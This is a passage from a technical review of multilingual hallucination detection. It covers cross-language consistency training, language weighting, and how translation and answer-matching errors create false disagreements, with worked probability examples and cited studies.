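The test has other limits. Llama 3.1 does not officially support Korean or Japanese. Gemini wrote the sentences that it later judged, which may have helped it. Park and colleagues treated a replacement as false if Wikidata did not contain it, but Wikidata is incomplete, so a few of the "false" statements may be true.

The work on models' internal layers suggests one way that languages could come to share errors. If a model retrieves facts in a language-independent form, a falsehood stored there should reach every language, as a true fact does. Better transfer would then reduce false alarms but make errors harder to detect. This is an inference, because Wang and colleagues traced how models lose right answers and did not study how wrong ones spread.

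### Training models to agree

Some researchers now train models to give the same answer in every language. Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2026), in *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models*, do this for mathematics without telling the model which answers are right. The model translates 1,000 English word problems into other languages and solves each one 32 times per language. Reinforcement learning then rewards answers that are common across all the attempts. With $\hat p(y \mid k)$ for the share of attempts in language $k$ that end in answer $y$, and $L$ for the number of languages, the reward is

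$$R(y) = \ln\left(\frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\hat p(y \mid k)\right).$$

Suppose a model makes 320 attempts at a problem across ten languages, and 240 end in 18 and 80 in 24. An answer of 18 gets a reward of $\ln 0.75 \approx -0.29$, and an answer of 24 gets $\ln 0.25 \approx -1.39$. Training therefore moves the model towards 18, even if the correct answer is 24.

This worked well on mathematics problems. Average accuracy on MGSM, a set of school-level problems, rose by 7.8 points for the smallest of three Qwen2.5 models and by 21.7 points, from 55.2% to 76.9%, for the largest. Answers from the 7-billion-parameter model also became more consistent within and across languages. Some of the gain may come from better formatting, because before training this model scored lower in Spanish and Russian than the 1.5-billion-parameter one, which is hard to explain by ability alone. Accuracy fell in English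 for the smallest model and in Swahili for the middle one.

Mathematics suits this reward because different routes to a solution tend to reach the right answer, and a model that can solve a problem in one language can often solve it in another. But a model may recall a fact in only one language. Suppose only the 32 Hindi attempts name the right founder of a company, and 200 of the other 288 attempts name the same wrong person. The right answer earns $\ln 0.1 \approx -2.30$ and the wrong one $\ln 0.625 \approx -0.47$, so training would push the model to give the wrong answer in Hindi as well. If the attempts in other languages named many different people instead, the right answer could earn the highest reward, and training would push the model to give it in those languages too.

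Such training could therefore make disagreement rarer without making factual answers more accurate. This is again an inference, since the published gains are in reasoning. Elhady and colleagues describe a variant that uses only the English answers as the target, and the risk seems greatest there. The model would learn to repeat its English errors in other languages, so comparing those answers with the English ones would no longer reveal the errors. A direct test would measure how often wrong factual answers match across languages, and how well disagreement predicts errors, before and after training.

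### Choosing and weighting languages

If right answers are lost because the system asks in the wrong language, it could ask in the home language of the fact. Goldman and colleagues tested this by adding hints to the question. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the following results on ECLeKTic:

| Information in the prompt | Overall success | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 34.5% | 62.3% |
| Advice to use knowledge from other languages | 35.3% | 64.4% |
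| Name of the home language | 41.4% | 70.0% |
| Home language and title of the Wikipedia article | 47.4% | 75.8% |
| The article text in the home language | 94.3% | 96.0% |

General advice made almost no difference, but naming the language added 7 points, so the model could evidently recall some of the missing facts with that hint. When given the article text, it nearly always answered correctly across languages, so its main difficulty was recall rather than understanding. This is a reason for a detector that can trigger a search to use the fact's home language as well as the user's.

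In practice, the system has to choose the language itself. *MLINGCONF* includes native-tone prompting, in which the model first identifies the language associated with the question and then answers in it. This method was 79.5% accurate on LSQA, compared with 77.7% for the best single language. The difference is about 15 questions out of 857, so it could be due to chance.

Confidence estimates improved more clearly. Native-tone prompting had an AUROC of 0.77, against 0.73 for the single language with the highest accuracy. One other language also reached 0.77, but only 45% of its answers were right. These results suggest that a system should identify the home language before it counts votes, but the AUROCs come from word probabilities, so they don't show that disagreement would become a better signal.

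The system could also give more weight to languages in which the model is more accurate. Suppose that a question has $m$ possible answers, that errors in different languages are independent, and that wrong answers are spread evenly. The best weight for a language with accuracy $a$ is then

$$w = \ln\frac{a(m-1)}{1-a}.$$

With ten possible answers, a language with 90% accuracy gets a weight of 4.39 and one with 30% gets 1.35. The stronger language would outvote three weaker ones that agree with each other, but not four. If the weaker languages share errors, as Korean and Japanese do in Llama, their combined weight should be lower than this formula gives.

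Galyukshev and Alimova did not use their estimates to weight answers, but the estimates could supply the accuracies. Overall accuracy in a language may be the wrong basis for the weights, though. If a model is generally more accurate in English than in Hindi, its Hindi answer would get less weight, even when the fact has been written about only in Hindi. The weights would have to reflect accuracy on facts of the same kind and origin, so the system would first have to identify the fact's home language.

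## Disagreements created by translation and answer matching

Two answers can appear to conflict even though the model was right in both languages. The system may have asked a different question in the check language, or misread the reply. Suppose a user asks in English who composed the score for *Jaws*, the 1975 film about a shark. The model knows in both English and Chinese that it was John Williams, and the system uses Chinese as the check language. The errors in this table are constructed, and any one of them could produce a false disagreement:

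| Stage | Error | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Translating the question | "Score" becomes the Chinese word for points in a game | The model answers a question about points |
| Rendering names | The title becomes the word for a jaw, but the film's Chinese title means "great white shark" | The model doesn't recognise the film and guesses |
| Answering | The model replies in English, and the translator, which expects Chinese, garbles the reply | The system receives nonsense |
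| Translating the answer back | The Chinese spelling, which follows the sound of the name, comes back as "John Willems" | The system sees a different person |
| Matching | The reply comes back as "John Williams, who won an Oscar for it" | A strict matcher rejects it, because "John Williams" doesn't imply an Oscar |

Rowen skips the fourth stage, while MKA goes through all five.

### Questions that change meaning

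The "Rock Cellar" question that Piratla and colleagues found is a real case of the first error. Restoring the name "Rock Basement" confirmed that the translation had caused the wrong answers. Another question, in Japanese, asked when an inscription was "published" instead of "issued". In the mixed-language MMLU, some questions ask whether statements are right or wrong, and the translation of "wrong" sometimes meant something closer to "bad".

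Asking again does not fix translation errors. If the Japanese question asks about publication, ten samples may all give the same wrong year, which looks like a real difference between the model's knowledge in Japanese and in English. Some of the 5 to 10% of cases that Piratla and colleagues classify as biased may therefore be translation errors. People checked the ECLeKTic translations, so such errors should be more common in a detector that relies on unchecked machine translation.

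### Names in another script

Even a correctly translated name can cause answers to disagree. Piratla and colleagues tested this by restoring names to their home-language form and leaving the rest of the translated question unchanged. For example, a German question about Kreeda Bharti would become "Wann wurde क्रीडा भारती gegründet?"

This recovered 60 to 70% of the accuracy that Gemini 2.0 models lost when the ECLeKTic questions were not in the home language. The remaining difference was not statistically significant. Most of the loss therefore came from translating the names rather than the other words.

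The original spelling also reveals the fact's home language, and that hint alone could help the model. But when Goldman and colleagues named the home language in the prompt, Gemini 2.0 Flash's transfer rate rose only about a fifth of the way to perfect transfer. The two measures differ, but the comparison suggests the hint explains only part of the recovery. The rest probably comes from the spelling itself, which matches the text the model learned from.

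Piratla and colleagues found little correlation between the number of languages that mention a name on the web and the number of languages in which the model answered correctly. A system therefore can't predict which names will cause problems by counting the languages they appear in.

These failures lie between translation noise and a knowledge gap, since the model stores the fact but fails to link it to the name in a new script. Either way, the detector raises a false alarm. An easy precaution is to keep the user's spelling in brackets after the translated name. This helps most when the user's language is also the fact's home language. An English question about Kreeda Bharti doesn't contain the Hindi spelling, so the system would have to find it first.

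### Poor translation and the Yoruba result

To support the suggestion that poor translation explains MKA's loss in Yoruba, Duwal cites scores for its translator, NLLB. The scores are in spBLEU, which measures the overlap between a machine translation and a human one on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Language | Into English | From English |
|---|---|---|
| Yoruba | 26.6 | 13.8 |
| Swahili | 48.1 | 37.9 |

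The low score for translation into Yoruba matters because MKA translates all six answers into Yoruba before comparing them. Duwal used a compressed version of NLLB with 1.3 billion parameters. If the scores come from a larger version, the translations may have been worse than the scores indicate.

MKA's results when it had to answer every Yoruba question support this explanation. It was right only about 20% of the time with high-resource check languages, and less often with low-resource ones. By comparison, Aya and Qwen got 39% and 32.5% right when asked directly in Yoruba. Right answers must therefore have been lost between the question and the final comparison.

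Translation quality is unlikely to be the only cause. Accuracy in Swahili also started at about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, despite much better translation scores. The embedding model that grades the answers may handle both languages poorly. MKA also lost accuracy in Japanese, where the languages it used for checking did not include Japanese.

Translation can also help a detector. In *AILS-NTUA at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, Karkani, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025) had Llama and Claude mark the false passages in answers, the task on which Creo and colleagues tested language-specialised models. Adding English translations to the prompt improved the overlap with human markings in all 13 non-English languages, for example from 0.425 to 0.527 in Arabic and from 0.454 to 0.468 in Spanish.

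The version with translations also combined the two models' markings, so translation may not account for all of the improvement. Scores on the second measure, the correlation with how many people had marked each passage, fell in five of the 13 languages. Still, the models were given the original text with the translation and could check one against the other, while MKA's matcher is given only the translation.

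### Translators that invent text

Translation systems also hallucinate, producing fluent text that has little to do with the original. *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a sentence about a marvellous view from a window that is translated as praise for friendly staff. The study used 3,415 suspicious translations that other researchers had picked from 1.8 million German sentences translated into English. Annotators had judged 323 of them to be hallucinations and 1,044 to contain less severe errors.

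Translation models rarely hallucinate between well-resourced languages. *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (Tang, Chatterjee and Garg, 2025) tested ALMA-7B-R, a language model trained for translation, on half a million English news sentences. An automatic detector flagged 0.01% of the German translations as hallucinations, 0.04% of the Czech and Russian ones, 0.08% of the Icelandic ones and 0.46% of the Chinese ones. Further training on examples of the model's own hallucinations cut the rate by an average of 96%.

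At these rates, invented text would cause few false alarms. Even if a system made twelve translations per question, each with the Chinese rate of 0.46%, only about 5% of questions would be affected. The risk may be higher for questions than for news, because factual questions often contain quoted titles, and Tang and colleagues found that quotation marks, web addresses and words in capitals could greatly increase it.

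The risk is much greater in languages with very little training text. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) reports that hallucinations were common when language models translated Dinka and Kanuri, two African languages. In some cases, the models invented every translation in a set of medical conversations. Some translations were on the right topic but unrelated to the sentence, so a quick check could easily miss the error.

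*Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (2026) describes how language models can also add fluent text to an otherwise sound translation. Even a small addition can lower a similarity score, as it did for the French answer in Duwal's cortex example.

A translator may also write in the wrong language. In *Mitigating Hallucinations and Off-target Machine Translation with Source-Contrastive and Language-Contrastive Decoding*, Sennrich, Vamvas and Mohammadshahi (2023) reduced this by favouring words likely for the requested language but unlikely for a wrong one. Together with a similar method against hallucination, this removed 67 to 83% of the worst translations by two small models. When the model being checked replies in the wrong language, as in the *Jaws* example, identifying the reply's language before translating it is a simple remedy.

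### Deciding whether two answers match

A matcher can produce false mismatches, which make right answers look suspect, and false matches, which hide real conflicts. Making the matcher stricter reduces false matches but increases false mismatches.

An embedding matcher accepts two answers if their similarity exceeds a cutoff, but embeddings capture more than meaning. When Piratla and colleagues plotted embeddings of answers in several languages, the two directions with the most variation often reflected the script. They had to use the third and fourth to show differences in meaning. A single cutoff may therefore reject more matching pairs when the scripts differ. Xing and colleagues compared correct answers across twelve languages and found an average similarity of 0.849, so Duwal's cutoff of 0.85 could reject many correct pairs if Duwal's embeddings behave similarly.

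An entailment model instead estimates whether one text implies another. Dale and colleagues tested how well an entailment model and two embedding models, LaBSE and LASER, detected hallucinated German-to-English translations by comparing each output with its source. The entailment score required each text to imply the other, as semantic entropy does. LaBSE had an AUROC of 0.917, the entailment model 0.909 and LASER 0.794, so the choice of embedding model mattered more than the choice between embeddings and entailment.

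The entailment and embedding methods made different kinds of errors. Entailment scores were nearly always close to 0 or 1, and entailment scoring often rejected translations that had left something out. It could also reject a short answer when comparing it with a fuller one. LaBSE ranked the severity of hallucinations better, but both embedding models missed most lesser translation errors. An embedding matcher might therefore accept two sentences that differ only in a year, a conflict that a hallucination detector needs to find.

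Language models are more flexible judges, but their reliability varies. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, showed five models a passage, a question and the correct answer in eleven languages, and asked whether the answer was correct. Every "incorrect" verdict was therefore an error. They measured consistency between languages by Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. If $a$ is the share of correct verdicts and $\kappa$ is Fleiss' kappa, the verdicts in two languages differ in a share $(1-\kappa)\,2a(1-a)$ of cases, which gives the last column:

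| Judge | Right answers rejected | Fleiss' kappa | Different verdicts in two languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2.3% | 0.14 | 4% |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 3.1% | 0.30 | 4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 6.5% | 0.36 | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 8.0% | 0.37 | 9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21.0% | 0.07 | 31% |

Fu and Liu conclude from an average kappa of about 0.3 across their tasks that such judges are not yet reliable. The figures on this task are less worrying, except for Llama's. Kappa can be low even when verdicts rarely differ, because a judge that accepts nearly everything would agree with itself most of the time by chance. GPT-3.5's low error rate doesn't show that it judges well, since a judge that accepted every answer would make no errors on this test. These judges also compared an answer with a passage, which is not quite the same as comparing two answers.

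Kyriakou and colleagues tested a judge closer to the one a detector needs. GPT-4.1 graded short factual answers in six languages, and two native speakers of each language independently graded 50 of them. The model's grades matched the human verdict on 90.3% of the answers overall. Agreement was lowest in Japanese, where almost all the model's errors were right answers marked wrong. In a detector, such errors would produce false alarms.

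Other studies suggest that results depend on the language and on how the judge was trained. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a survey, cites very low agreement between LLM judges and people in Marathi, Bengali and Punjabi. In *Truth Knows No Language* (2025), however, a Gemma 2 model trained to judge truthfulness agreed with people about as well as they agreed with one another in every language tested.

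Rowen's judge compares answers in two languages, which is harder. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) had models choose between an English answer and one in another language, and their accuracy varied strongly with the region the other language comes from. One model did very well in English but worse with other languages, possibly because its training included only comparisons within a single language.

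Asking the judge the same question in several languages and taking a vote is not a reliable fix. In *When Languages Disagree* (2026), voting lowered accuracy from 67.0% to 50.4% on one of six question sets and from 58.6% to 49.0% on another. It raised accuracy by about one percentage point on each of the other four.

### Long answers

Long answers rarely match as a whole, so a system has to compare them claim by claim. In *Found in Translation*, Gupta, Mehta and colleagues translated answers from 30 languages into English and had a language model split them into claims. It then checked what share of the translated answer's claims the English answer supported (precision), and what share of the English answer's claims the translated one supported (recall). The consistency score is the harmonic mean of the two:

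$$F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Suppose an English answer makes 20 claims and a Hindi answer makes 8. The English answer supports 6 of the 8, and the Hindi answer supports 7 of the 20. Then $P$ is 0.75, $R$ is 0.35 and $F$ is about 0.48. Most of the shortfall comes from claims the Hindi answer left out, and these omissions don't show whether the English claims are true. In a real example from Gupta and colleagues, Llama 3 explained Mendel's laws of inheritance in 365 words in English but 85 in Hindi (after translation). A hallucination detector should therefore count contradictions separately from omissions.

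Gupta and colleagues also measured how much the procedure itself lowers the score. They translated English answers into ten languages and back, and compared the results with the originals. The information should have been identical, but the scores ranged from 0.86 in Japanese and Tamil to 0.94 in Russian and Spanish. Some of the loss may come from the claim checker rather than the translator. Native speakers rated how well translations preserved the information, and their average scores were between 4.10 and 4.59 out of 5.

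For comparison, the models' own consistency scores ranged from 0.32 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.68 for GPT-4o. Translation and matching errors are therefore too small to explain most of the inconsistency between long answers. They could still greatly affect a detector that flags an answer for one unsupported claim.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a system compares a right answer with six others that are also right, and each comparison has an independent 5% chance of a false mismatch. The chance of at least one false mismatch is

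$$1 - 0.95^6 \approx 0.26.$$

A rule that flags any mismatch would therefore flag about 26% of these right answers. Requiring more mismatches reduces the problem:

| False mismatches per comparison | Flag after one mismatch | Flag after two | Flag after three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 26% | 3% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 47% | 11% | 2% |
| 20% | 74% | 34% | 10% |

In the earlier Bayes example, 25% of right answers drew a disagreement because the model was wrong in the check language. If false mismatches affect 26% of the remaining right answers, the total rises to about 45%. Keeping the other figures the same,

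$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{disagreement}) = \frac{0.30 \times 0.80}{0.30 \times 0.80 + 0.70 \times 0.45} = \frac{0.240}{0.555} \approx 0.43.$$

Only 43% of flagged answers would then be wrong, instead of 58%. Out of 1,000 answers, the system would withhold 315 correct ones instead of 175. It would also flag a few more wrong answers because of false mismatches, but this would raise the 43% only to about 45%.

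Rowen searches only when at least three of its six pairs conflict, which protects it well against independent errors. But it translates six rewordings of one question into the same language, so its errors are unlikely to be independent. If the translator gets the title *Jaws* wrong in one rewording, it may do so in all six. If that happened with 5% of questions, the false alarm rate from this source would be close to 5%, compared with 0.2% if each pair had an independent 5% chance of error. Using six different languages makes shared errors less likely, since Tang and colleagues found that hallucinations occurred on different sentences when translating into different languages.

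### Controls for translation and matching errors

The most direct control is to use questions that people have translated or corrected, as Goldman and colleagues did for ECLeKTic. Kyriakou and colleagues used human translations for one of their two question sets, but the other included machine translations into Polish and Russian. Human translation is practical for an experiment but not for a system that answers users immediately. Researchers could run the same detector on human and machine translations to measure how many false alarms machine translation adds.

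Questions with numerical answers largely remove the need for a matcher. About 18% of the ECLeKTic questions ask for a year. For these, Piratla and colleagues used a simple program to extract the years from the answers and compare them exactly, because their judging model made slightly more errors outside English.

Even years can be matched incorrectly. If the question asks when a building opened, a program that takes the first year in "Construction began in 1959 and the building opened in 1973" will pick the wrong one. A Hindi answer may write 1973 as १९७३, and a Thai answer may give 2516, the same year in the Buddhist calendar. A mistranslated question can still lead to the wrong year, so this control addresses errors in matching but not in the earlier stages.

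A round-trip check translates the question back and compares it with the original. Piratla and colleagues found "Rock Cellar" this way. The check can reject a good translation if the error occurs in the back-translation. For example, English "crust" may correctly become Spanish "corteza" and then return as "bark". The check can also miss an error if the translator makes the same mistake in both directions. A system could translate a rejected question again or leave that language out of the vote.

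To measure the errors of the whole pipeline, researchers could use facts that the model surely knows, such as those it gets right in every one of ten samples in both languages. Any disagreement on these questions would come almost entirely from translation or matching. About 450 pairs would be enough to estimate a false mismatch rate of 5% to within roughly 2 points. If $d$ is the share of right answers that draw a disagreement and $m$ is the share that false mismatches alone would flag, the share with a real disagreement is

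$$t = \frac{d-m}{1-m}.$$

With $d = 0.45$ and $m = 0.26$, $t$ is about 0.26, close to the 25% in the example. This corrects the average but doesn't show which flags are false. Well-known facts also tend to involve familiar names, so the measured rate is probably too low for obscure ones.

These controls appear mostly in studies that measure consistency or knowledge transfer. Rowen and MKA, as published, include none of them, and SAC3's filter for rewordings that change the meaning works only within one language. MKA used multiple-choice questions, so it could have avoided much of the problem by having the model answer with the letter of an option. It could then have compared the letters directly, without translating the answers back or choosing a similarity cutoff.
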